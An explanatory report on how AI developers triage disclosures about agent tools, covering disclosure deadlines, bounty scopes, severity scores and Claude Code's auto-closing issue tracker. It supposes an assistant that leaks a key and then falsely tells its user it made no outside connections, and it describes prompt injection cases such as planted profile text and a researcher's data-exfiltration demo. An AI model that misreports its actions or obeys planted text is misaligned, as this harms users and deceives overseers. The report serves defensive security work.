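# How AI developers triage public reports of safety and security problems in agent tools

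## What happens to a report about an AI agent tool

An AI agent tool is software in which an AI model takes actions as well as answering questions. For example, a coding assistant may run commands on a computer, edit files or call other online services. Users and independent researchers report problems with these tools to the developers. Most reports describe ordinary bugs, such as a crash or a garbled display. A few describe harmful behavior by the AI, or a security flaw that would let an outsider take data or gain control. The developer triages each report by deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is, who handles it and how soon.

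### Why agent tools are open to hostile text

An agent tool needs credentials to do useful work, such as passwords, access keys or the permissions of the person who started it. It also needs to read things its user did not write. A coding assistant fixing a bug may open a stranger's bug report, a downloaded library or a web page. In conventional software, programmers draw a trust boundary between input the program may act on and input it must treat as possibly hostile. That boundary is hard to draw around a language model, because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's web page as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that developers can label the data or train a model to favour real instructions. Both methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying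 technology does not make.

Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. NDTV's *Job Seeker Cameron Mattis Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick* describes a harmless case. Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. A recruiter then sent him a message with a job opportunity and a flan recipe. The recruiting tool could send email, as the Daily Dot explained, so a line in a stranger's profile changed a real message. If the tool had also had access to the recruiter's files, it might have attached one of them.

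The NCSC compares the model to a "confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its privileges on their behalf. The Record reported the NCSC's conclusion that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. This complicates triage because a vendor cannot fully fix every reported prompt injection with a patch, and has to decide which successful injections are flaws in its product and which are a known limit of the model.

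### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that text in a project file can make a coding assistant send its user's access key to an outside server. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of such a problem into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

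At the discovery stage, Mara decides what to test and whether to tell anyone. She may have mistaken a feature for a flaw, or an attacker may have found the flaw first. She may also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* acknowledges that finders have incentives not to report, sometimes including cash.

Someone who reports a problem picks from the channels the vendor offers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for vulnerability reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. About 16% published rules for reporting but paid nothing, and the remaining 21 vendors (8%) gave little more than a contact address.

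A report sent to a security email address or a bounty platform stays private, which allows coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many tools also have a public issue tracker, a website where anyone can report a problem, comment or vote. Attackers can read a security report filed there as soon as the vendor can.

On a public tracker, the report also joins a queue of ordinary bugs, where a stale rule may close it automatically after a period without activity. GitHub offers a ready-made tool for this called *Close Stale Issues and PRs*. By default, it labels an issue stale after 60 idle days and closes it as "not planned" seven days later. Any comment restarts the count. Maintainers can exempt issues that carry a chosen label, and Anthropic's tracker for its coding assistant, Claude Code, exempts issues that reach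 ten votes. Under GitHub's defaults, a severe report that nobody labels or discusses can close after 67 days, while a minor complaint stays open as long as people keep commenting on it.

Feedback buttons inside the product are the easiest channel to use but probably the worst one for Mara. Her message may go to a product team that counts complaints, and she may never get a reply.

An analyst at the vendor or the bounty platform then checks whether the report is valid, usually by trying to reproduce the flaw. This is harder with agent tools, since a model may follow a planted instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. The analyst may also close the report as out of scope, meaning that the programme does not cover this kind of problem. A report closed this way may still be accurate. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw found by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in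 widely used software, the team publishes the details under the status "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's reasoning. Project Zero (2019) credits this practice with a marked improvement in vendors' triage, though a lone researcher has less leverage over vendors.

If the analyst accepts the report, the vendor rates its severity, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A rating can be too low if the analyst sees that Mara's demonstration leaked only a dummy key and overlooks what a real key would give access to. It can be too high if the vendor withholds information, because the NVD then assumes the worst and gives a flaw published with no details a score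 of 10.0.

The rating helps developers decide when to act on a report. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* sets out four possible outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. "Defer" means taking no action for now, but a deferred report is effectively dropped if nobody comes back to it.

Engineers then write the fix, and ideally Mara confirms that it works. Project Zero recalls several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. In an agent tool, the engineers may be unable to stop the model from following planted text, so they limit what it can do, for instance by having the tool ask the user before any data leaves the machine. The patch can also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. In the Project Zero post *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers now exploit a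 flaw as soon as its patch is released.

If there is a bounty, the vendor sets the payment under its own rules. Mara may get less than she expected because the vendor rated the flaw less severe than she did, or nothing because someone else reported it first. Piao and colleagues note that earlier research consistently found bug hunters frustrated by severity disputes, slow replies and limited feedback.

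The vendor should also publish a security advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. If the vendor fixes the flaw without announcing it, users of older versions have no reason to update quickly. The OpenSSF guide calls for public disclosure even when one of the project's own maintainers found the flaw, so that everyone concerned can act.

An advisory often carries a CVE, a public identifier for one software vulnerability, which scanners and security teams use to track it. Organisations known as numbering authorities assign these identifiers, and the authority for a product is often its own vendor. The company with the most to lose from a CVE therefore often gets the first say. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) limit that power:

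- Once a flaw is public, a vendor that declines to assign a CVE, or does not answer within 72 hours, loses the decision to a higher body in the programme.
- No authority may refuse a CVE solely because the technology is AI.

Mara's position is weaker while the flaw is still private. If the vendor decides there is no vulnerability, she has to open a dispute. Without a CVE, a customer's scanner may well miss even a severe flaw.

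Finally, Mara publishes her technical account, either on a date she and the vendor agreed on or when her deadline runs out. If she publishes before a fix exists, attackers learn of the flaw while users have no update to install. If she waits indefinitely, the vendor can keep delaying the fix. Even after the vendor releases an update, the flaw remains on every machine whose owner has not installed it.

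### The 90-day deadline

The customary deadline is 90 days from the report. Google's researchers adopted it because they were disappointed with the results of letting vendors choose the publication date, which they had done for more than a decade. By Project Zero's account, many fixes took over six months and some never came. A vendor has little reason to rush if it believes that only it and the reporter know about a flaw, but the researchers had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws.

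When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline to the whole company, it called the length "middle-of-the-road". At the time, CERT/CC allowed 45 days, the bug-buying programme ZDI allowed 120, and Yahoo already used 90. Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. The change followed a public quarrel a month earlier, when Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft and Apple products before either company had fixed them (eWeek, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*).

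Vendors mostly meet the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and disclosed only 95 of them without a patch. These figures show that a deadline gets Project Zero's own reports fixed. They are weaker evidence that software as a whole became safer, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

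The obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that its reports typically cover one part of a longer exploit chain, and that anyone able to build the rest could manage without the team's help. It makes an exception for design flaws and logic bugs, which take little extra work to exploit. Many flaws in agent tools seem closer to this exception because the attack may consist of ordinary sentences, so Project Zero's reply is less reassuring for these tools.

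Some organisations are shortening the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish flaws 60 days after reporting them from February 2027, and 30 days after from January 2028, whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. From January 2027, it allows 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Both organisations' main reason is that AI makes a second party much more likely to find the same flaw before the deadline. Vendors warned Google that too tight a deadline could lead them to fix less severe bugs before worse ones, which is presumably one reason Google is shortening its deadline in steps.

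### Security reports and safety reports

Mara reports that an outsider could use a flaw to gain data, access or control they should not have, which makes hers a security report. A safety report is about harmful behavior by the AI itself, whether or not an attacker is involved. If an assistant deletes a user's photographs while tidying a folder, and no attacker is involved, the user would file a safety report rather than a security report.

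Some reports describe both a security problem and a safety problem. Suppose that after sending the key to the outside server, Mara's assistant tells its user that it made no outside connections. The leak is a security problem, and the false statement is a safety problem that would exist even if the connection had been harmless.

Part of a report of this kind can go unaddressed when different teams handle different types of problem. Piao and colleagues note that Google, for example, has a dedicated channel for abuse risks. A security team could block the connection, publish an advisory and close the case before anyone has asked why the assistant misled its user. Safety reports also have fewer established procedures. Under the CVE rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, so a purely behavioural problem will normally get no CVE. The customary 90-day disclosure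 deadline also developed around vulnerabilities.

### What a vote count measures

How urgent a report is depends on how much damage the flaw does when exploited (severity), how many users it affects (exposure) and how likely someone is to exploit it. CVSS measures severity, and the NVD states that it "is not a measure of risk". A triage guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise treats technical impact separately from evidence that attackers have a working way to exploit the flaw or are already doing so. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity has no bearing on whether attackers will discover it, only on what it does to users.

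Votes measure none of these directly. They count the people who noticed a problem, found the report and cared enough to click. In an invented example, a tool with 100,000 users has two faults, both present on every machine, so exposure is identical. The first is a flickering display, which bothers 20,000 people. If one in a hundred of them votes, the report gets 200 votes. The second is Mara's key leak, which is far more severe but shows nothing on the screen. If ten people notice it and vote at the same rate, the expected count is a tenth of a vote.

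Votes carry some information. Many duplicate reports of an obvious fault are fair evidence that it affects many people, and press coverage may make exploitation more likely by showing attackers where to look. Private reports collect no public votes, so their priority depends on the analyst's judgement from the start. The reports most at risk of being overlooked are severe ones filed on a public tracker, perhaps because the user did not recognise a security problem or could not find a private channel. Developers have other ways to catch these, such as labels, exemptions from rules that close inactive reports, and staff who read what comes in. Only real cases can show whether these measures are enough, or whether ranking by popularity places severe but little-noticed problems too low.

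## What 264 AI vendors say they will accept

A vendor's written policy can determine what happens to a report before anyone assesses the flaw's severity. Piao and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh examined what vendors say they will accept, in the same survey that counted vendors' reporting channels. They published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### How the researchers chose and read the policies

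Piao and colleagues chose vendors from nine AI-related categories, such as code assistants and model providers, in the product lists that the market analyst Gartner keeps for software buyers. They did not select vendors by their marketing, because many companies advertise AI that they hardly use. After merging the entries of companies with several products, they had 264 vendors. The sample leaves out firms that merely put a chatbot on their website, so the findings may not apply to them.

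The researchers then searched for each vendor's reporting policy on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, on the open web, and in security.txt files, a standard place for a website to state how to report flaws. They found no policy or contact address for 96 vendors. For the rest, they found 168 documents, ranging from full bounty rules to a few lines around an email address.

Only 48 vendors (18% of the sample) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in these documents. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To test whether different people would sort them the same way, two researchers independently coded the same 100 randomly chosen units. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, one researcher then coded the remaining 322 units alone.

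The researchers used archived web pages and the platforms' change logs to find 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting prompt injection reports in 2020. Changes remained rare until 2023, but at least twenty companies made one in 2024. More than 57% of the changes concerned which products or flaws qualify.

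### Which reports qualify

Overall, 36% of vendors had no reporting channel. The share was 8% among model providers and 68% among vendors of data science platforms, whose products may be harder for an outsider to reach. This difference matters for agent tools because a coding assistant often runs on another company's model, so someone who finds a flaw may not know which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or name the AI services they depend on.

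Among the vendors that do mention AI, acceptance depends heavily on the kind of problem. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies placed each kind in or out of scope:

| Kind of problem | Meaning | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | Acting without the required permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
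| Prompt injection | Planted text that a model follows as an instruction | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | Dangerous, abusive or unsafe content | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | Getting a model past its own safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | A false statement that a model presents as fact | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so they show a pattern more reliably than exact rates. Vendors readily accept problems they can describe as ordinary security breaches, whatever technique caused them. On this view, a vendor should fix a leak of customer data whether the attacker used a database exploit or a sentence in English. Vendors are much less willing to accept problems defined by what the model writes.

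The wording of a report may therefore affect whether a vendor accepts it. Mara's key leak is a prompt injection, which four policies exclude, but it also gives an outsider access to private data, which no policy excludes. She would do better to begin her report with the stolen key than with the planted text.

Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most other flaws, and four paid less.

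### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort all 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell reporters what to do with an AI flaw. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite reports of AI flaws and explain how they judge the reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, offered a way to report AI flaws without a reward, such as an email address.

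The 115 "silent" vendors offer a way to report flaws but have not updated their policies to cover AI. A silent vendor may still accept a report. Cursor, a coding tool company, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention that type of flaw. For 49 of these vendors, the bounty platform's form includes a category for AI flaws, so a researcher can submit a report without knowing whether it qualifies.

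The other 103 vendors are "restrictive". This label can mislead, because only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel, and some are probably young companies that have not yet set up a security process.

### Do the reasons for exclusion hold for agents?

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems, and most of them make more sense for a chatbot than for an agent.

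Seven vendors said that some reports describe expected behaviour. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, called certain issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Language models are normally swayed by the text they read, but the test for an agent should be whether the user would have expected its action. A user who asks an assistant to fix a bug expects it to read the project's files, but not to send a key to a stranger.

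The reason is stronger when the user has knowingly turned off a safeguard. In one mode, Claude Code edits files in the project folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who chose the mode responsible for this. In the tool's documentation, Anthropic also makes users responsible for checking commands before approving them. Yet the same documentation describes a feature to reduce "prompt fatigue", which suggests that Anthropic does not count on users to read every request carefully.

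Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. This reason applies well to agents, because their actions leave evidence that a vendor can fairly ask to see, such as a changed file or a connection to an outside server. Google makes a related argument that a jailbreak, in which users manipulate their own assistant, only "impacts a user's own session". That argument does not apply to prompt injection, because a stranger writes the text and the user suffers the harm.

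Five vendors excluded problems that testers cannot reproduce. Meta's wording was "cannot consistently be reproduced". Inconsistency is a poor reason to dismiss an attack on an agent, because the attacker does not need it to work every time. Suppose planted text succeeds on 5% of attempts and 60 people's assistants read it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Instead of dismissing the report, an analyst could ask the reporter for a success rate over a stated number of runs.

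Two vendors argued that they could not patch the problem. OpenAI wrote that model security issues are not standalone flaws that "can be fixed directly". That may be true of the model, but developers can still limit what the tool around it can do.

Finally, four vendors considered the risk low. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". A vendor that accepts a risk because it is low should reassess it whenever it gives the tool new abilities. Misleading a tool that only summarises code is a nuisance, but the same trick is serious once the tool can also change the code.

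### Written policies and reported incidents

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with publicly reported harm. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and linked 320 of them to vendors in their sample.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. Vendors' policies focused on technical flaws, such as data leaks and stolen models. At first glance, this suggests vendors are asking for the wrong reports.

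The comparison is weaker than it looks, as the researchers acknowledge. The database depends on press coverage and public submissions, so it over-represents problems that people notice. An offensive chatbot reply makes a good news story, but a vendor may fix a key leak quietly, and an attacker who uses a leaked key may never be caught. Incident counts therefore have the same main weakness as vote counts. The finding still supports a more modest recommendation from the study that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel.

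The researchers also found that policies lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. A vendor may have accepted reports of an attack under its general terms before its policy named that attack, so even a long delay does not prove neglect.

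The main limit of any study of written policies is that it cannot show how many reports a vendor rejects, how long fixes take or whether analysts apply the rules consistently. It also misses private programmes, which ten of the vendors ran. Vendors can also change their practice without visibly changing their policy. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger used a prompt injection to make Claude send a user's private data to his own account. According to TechRadar, Anthropic now treats such vulnerabilities as reportable, though a researcher might not have guessed this from the line in its policy that excludes "model content and responses".

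### Five current policies

Several large vendors have changed their rules since the study's data ended in August 2025. Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google's staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new programme has eight categories, and the most serious covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google merged its rewards for abuse and security problems into one table.

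Reports differ on whether Google's programme covers prompt injection. TechRadar lists it among the covered vulnerabilities, while OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it among the excluded content issues. Both could be right if Google excludes an injection that only changes the model's text output and rewards one that steals data or alters an account.

Anthropic used to let reporters choose between a paid bounty and an unpaid disclosure programme. In May, it closed the unpaid programme to new reports and sent everyone to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Security Policy* (2026) for Codex, its coding agent, directs reports to the platform Bugcrowd. OpenAI has also added a bounty for safety problems, including abuse of its agents. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for the safety bounty, and DIGIT reports a maximum of $100,000 for OpenAI's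 security bounty.

In July, GitHub (2026) split its bounty into a public programme and VIP, an invitation-only programme for proven researchers. The table below compares how the five vendors' rules apply to agent tools. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Vendor | Channel | What qualifies | Notable exclusions | Response time | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HackerOne; email for model safety | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations; effects of automatically accepted edits | Acknowledgement in 3 business days | No maximum in the policy text |
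| OpenAI | Bugcrowd | Security flaws, including in Codex; separately, abuse of its agents | Jailbreaks | — | $100,000 for security; $7,500 for safety |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak data | Jailbreaks and other content issues | — | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Security Response Center | Prompt injection that steals data or misuses a user's privileges; some harmful content | Extracting the standing instructions given to a model | — | — |
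| GitHub | HackerOne | Proven ways around a security control | Prompt injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool | No figure; faster for VIPs | $10,000 public; $30,000 or more for VIPs |

The top rewards are not directly comparable. OpenAI's $100,000 is the maximum for its whole security bounty, so it does not show what a typical flaw in Codex would earn. Vendors can also exclude jailbreaks and still consider them important. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, and Anthropic ran an invitation-only programme in 2025 that paid up to $25,000. These vendors prefer to pay selected researchers for a few kinds of jailbreak rather than invite the public to report all of them.

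The biggest disagreement is over who is responsible when an agent reads hostile text. GitHub argues that users decide which content to trust, so it generally holds them responsible for the result when they ask an AI tool to analyse untrusted code that contains a prompt injection. This argument has some merit because GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for them all, and programmers have long known that running a stranger's code is dangerous.

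However, reading a file is different from running it. A user may ask an assistant to examine a project because they do not yet trust it. In conventional software, opening a text file does not normally give the file's author control of the computer, so users have little reason to expect this from an assistant. GitHub does want reports of attacks that bypass one of its security controls without requiring the user to actively trust malicious content, but whether a report qualifies may depend on how an analyst interprets "trust".

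GitHub made its other changes in response to a growing queue of reports. It now requires a working demonstration of the flaw and limits newcomers to four reports until they establish a record on HackerOne. The public reward for a critical flaw fell from at least $20,000 to $10,000 (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). Established researchers get faster answers and at least three times the public reward for a critical flaw.

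A reporter's record is probably a better guide than votes to whether a report is valid. It doesn't show how serious the flaw is, though, and a newcomer's first report may be the most serious one in the queue. GitHub reduces this problem by admitting anyone with a single critical finding to the VIP programme, but a newcomer's first critical finding still earns the lower reward and waits in the slower queue.

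Anthropic's rules create a different risk for reporters, who may earn nothing for a severe and accurate report. The company is working on a broad fix for flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission requests, and it warns that it will probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This saves analysts from handling the same weakness many times, but they have to be sure that the planned fix covers each flaw reported.

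Response times are the least developed part of these policies. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI gave a timeline for responding, against 31% of the others, but a timeline for responding does not commit a vendor to a date for a fix. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for fixing the problem. It also asks reporters not to publish anything without its written permission. The deadlines it sets for other organisations do not apply to its own products, so researchers who follow its rules cannot hold it to a comparable deadline.

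### Severity schemes made for AI

Once a report qualifies, the vendor has to rate its severity. CVSS was designed for conventional software, and several organisations have built schemes that take more account of how AI systems fail.

Microsoft has worked on this for longest among the five. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's "bug bar", the guide it uses to triage security flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) then announced a separate severity table for AI. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its result and by what the victim has to do:

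- If the attacker can steal another user's data or use that user's privileges without any action by the victim, the flaw is "Critical".
- If the attack needs one or more clicks from the victim, it is "Important".
- If the attacker can only influence the model's output, the table assigns no severity.

Microsoft rates flaws that reveal information about a model by how confidential that information is. Stealing a confidential model is Critical, for example, while copying one that is already public is Low. Harmful content gets no severity rating. Microsoft only decides whether it is in scope, taking into account how detailed the answer is and whether the information is easily available elsewhere. A triage team can therefore use the table to rank two data leaks against each other, but not to rank a data leak against dangerous advice.

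Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. The rules state that such risks "are often inherent to product features", a phrase Piao and colleagues used for their title. Google concludes that it should often keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. Piao and colleagues note that Google rates a problem's impact and probability separately. Separate ratings let a triage team see whether a report scored low because the harm is small or because it seems unlikely.

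0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. It extended its scope to agents in March 2026. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, sets out four criteria for judging an agent flaw:

- Violation class: whether the attacker can read data, change it or run commands.
- Impact: high, medium or low, depending on what the attacker reaches.
- Attack vector: high if the victim need do nothing unusual or extra, medium if a routine action triggers the attack, and low if the attacker must deceive the victim into a particular step.
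- Scope: whether the flaw affects one product, a class of products or products from many vendors.

Eddings gives no formula for combining the four, so the final judgement is left to 0DIN's analysts. Jailbreaks do have a formula, which yields a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two are the shares of vendors and models affected. Retargetability is how well the technique works across different kinds of forbidden content, and fidelity is how useful the answer is. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every vendor's models scores 10. One that works equally well but affects only a tenth of vendors and a tenth of models scores 6.4. Scoring breadth this way may be sensible for a programme that covers the whole industry, but a vendor triaging its own product would have less reason to give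 a jailbreak a lower score for not affecting competitors.

The most ambitious scheme comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts the CVSS score for the dangers of agents. Huang (2026) presented the latest draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP lists ten factors that can amplify a flaw in an agent. Spektion, a security company, explains that the scheme combines the CVSS score with an agent risk score, a threat-level multiplier and a factor for existing protections.

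An earlier version, which the AI security company Lakera described in 2025, averaged the CVSS and agent risk scores before adjusting for threat. A flaw with a CVSS score of 6 in an agent with a risk score of 9 averaged 7.5. But a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 in an agent with a risk score of 5 dropped to 7, even though the method was meant to capture how agents make flaws worse. The scheme was still a draft in mid-2026, so a vendor that adopted it now might have to rescore its reports later.

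Anthropic has proposed another scheme, this one for jailbreaks, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists the scheme's four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. None of them covers what the model is connected to, which seems a serious gap for agent tools. Resilient Cyber objects that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

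### One report under two schemes

Mara's report of the leaked access key shows how much depends on the details of a scheme.

Under Microsoft's table, the leak is a prompt injection that steals another user's data, so it is either Critical or Important. If the assistant asks for permission before connecting and the user clicks "yes", the flaw is Important. If the assistant connects without asking, the rating depends on whether the user's original request counts as interaction, which the table does not specify. Critical seems the better rating because the user only used the tool normally, but a stricter analyst could choose Important.

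Under 0DIN's criteria, the flaw is a read violation with high impact, since Eddings lists access keys as a high-impact example. The attack vector is probably zero-click. Eddings's example of a top submission counts as requiring no action from the victim, even though the agent leaks secrets after its user asks it to review a planted bug report. The scope is the lowest of the three levels, because Mara has shown the flaw in only one product. If her demonstration required the user to paste the hostile text into the assistant, 0DIN would reject her submission.

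0DIN's *Program Scope* lists payments of $1,000 to $5,000 for a read violation and up to $15,000 for running unauthorised commands. These rates could undervalue Mara's flaw, because a stolen key may let the attacker run commands on another system. Microsoft avoids this problem by rating data theft and misuse of privileges the same.

Both schemes would rank the report near the top for severity, regardless of how many people voted for it. GitHub might never rate it, because under its rules on shared responsibility, an analyst could close the report on the grounds that the user chose to open the project.

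## Claude Code's public tracker and its ten-vote rule

Outside the bounty, Claude Code users file about 2,000 reports a week as issues on a public GitHub tracker. Anyone with a GitHub account can vote for an issue by adding a thumbs-up to its opening post. Anthropic uses scripts and AI models to label issues, match duplicates and close inactive ones. The scripts are public, so outsiders can see exactly how a vote affects an issue.

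### How an inactive issue closes

Anthropic's "sweep" script closes inactive issues. The steps below describe the copy on the code-hosting site GitCode as of 29 May 2026, and Anthropic may have changed the script since.

1. The script lists open issues, starting with those that have gone longest without an update. It examines up to 1,000 of them in each run.
2. It skips any issue that has ten or more thumbs-up, that a maintainer has assigned to someone, or that is locked against new comments.
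3. It adds the label "stale" to the rest if they have had no update for 14 days.
4. Once the label has been on for 14 days, the script checks the votes again and looks for new comments. If the issue still has fewer than ten votes and no person has commented since the label went on, the script closes it as "not planned".

An inactive report with fewer than ten votes closes after about 28 days, less than a third of the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. With ten or more votes, it can stay open for years. The script counts only thumbs-up on the opening post, not on comments, even those that explain the cause of a bug.

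A comment, even from the original reporter, also keeps an issue open and restarts the 14-day count, so someone who wants to keep an unpopular issue open for a year has to comment about 13 times. If the issue closes, an automatic message invites the user to open a new one, which starts with no votes.

Until about February 2026, the ten-vote rule protected only feature requests, so the script could still close an inactive bug report that had hundreds of votes. Anthropic then extended the protection to every type of issue. The same change fixed a bug that had made the script close issues even after users replied to the stale warning. Around the same time, Anthropic began posting a comment to explain each label. Before that, reporters saw only the label and, some days later, a closing message.

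### No exemption for security

The sweep script does not check issues for security or severity labels, so a report of stolen passwords gets the same 28 days as a report of a display glitch, and ten votes keep either one open.

Some other projects exempt security issues from automatic closure. Under the *Close stale issues* rule of Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, an issue becomes stale after 90 days and closes 30 days later unless it has one of several exempt labels, including those for security issues and bugs that maintainers have confirmed. Superset, a data visualisation program from the Apache Software Foundation, closes issues after 60 days plus a further seven, but also exempts those labelled as security problems.

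Anthropic could add a similar exemption with little work, because its script already reads each issue's labels when checking whether it is stale. But a security label protects a report only if someone recognises the problem and applies the label. Electron's exemption for confirmed bugs helps with this because it covers a bug that a maintainer has reproduced, even if nobody has noticed its security implications.

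A public security label also shows attackers where to look for an unfixed flaw. Anthropic could avoid this by assigning the issue to an employee instead, since assigned issues are already exempt from being marked stale. However, the closing step does not check for an assignee, so an issue assigned after it is marked stale can still close if nobody comments or removes the stale label.

A longer wait would give inactive reports more time, but would not make inactivity a better measure of importance. Inactivity was a poor guide to relevance even with a wait of 18 months to two years, according to *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* (2026), Next.js' account of the web framework's switch to closing issues based on evidence.

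### How many issues bots close

*Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) examines the tracker's public data as of 14 March 2026. Its author, a GitHub user, asked the questions, and Claude gathered the data and wrote the text. The tracker had received 32,769 issues in about 13 months, and 5,978 were still open. New issues had averaged 2,003 a week over the previous four weeks.

Claude estimates that bots made 49% to 71% of all closures. GitHub records who closed each issue, but checking all 26,792 closed issues would have exceeded its limit on automated requests, so Claude counted labels instead. The table combines these counts with the time limits in Anthropic's settings and workflows.

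| Label | Reason for closing | Time limit after labelling or notice | Closed issues with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate | Resembles another issue | 3 days | 10,069 |
| autoclose | Inactive | 14 days | 5,502 |
| stale | Inactive | 14 days | 3,147 |
| invalid | Does not appear to concern Claude Code | 3 days | 918 |
| needs-info | Reporter has not supplied details | 7 days | 15 |
| needs-repro | Reporter has not supplied steps to reproduce the problem | 7 days | 11 |

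The lower estimate counts only the duplicate and stale labels:

(10,069 + 3,147) ÷ 26,792 ≈ 49%

The upper estimate adds the autoclose and invalid labels, then subtracts about 604 issues that carried more than one of these labels:

(10,069 + 3,147 + 5,502 + 918 − 604) ÷ 26,792 ≈ 71%

Neither figure is a strict limit. A person may have closed some of the issues labelled as duplicates, which would make even 49% too high. The lower estimate also doesn't correct for issues with both labels, though this could change it by only about two percentage points. The upper estimate may include invalid issues that their own reporters closed, as azkore acknowledges. Still, bots seem to make a large share of closures, and anyone can repeat the label counts.

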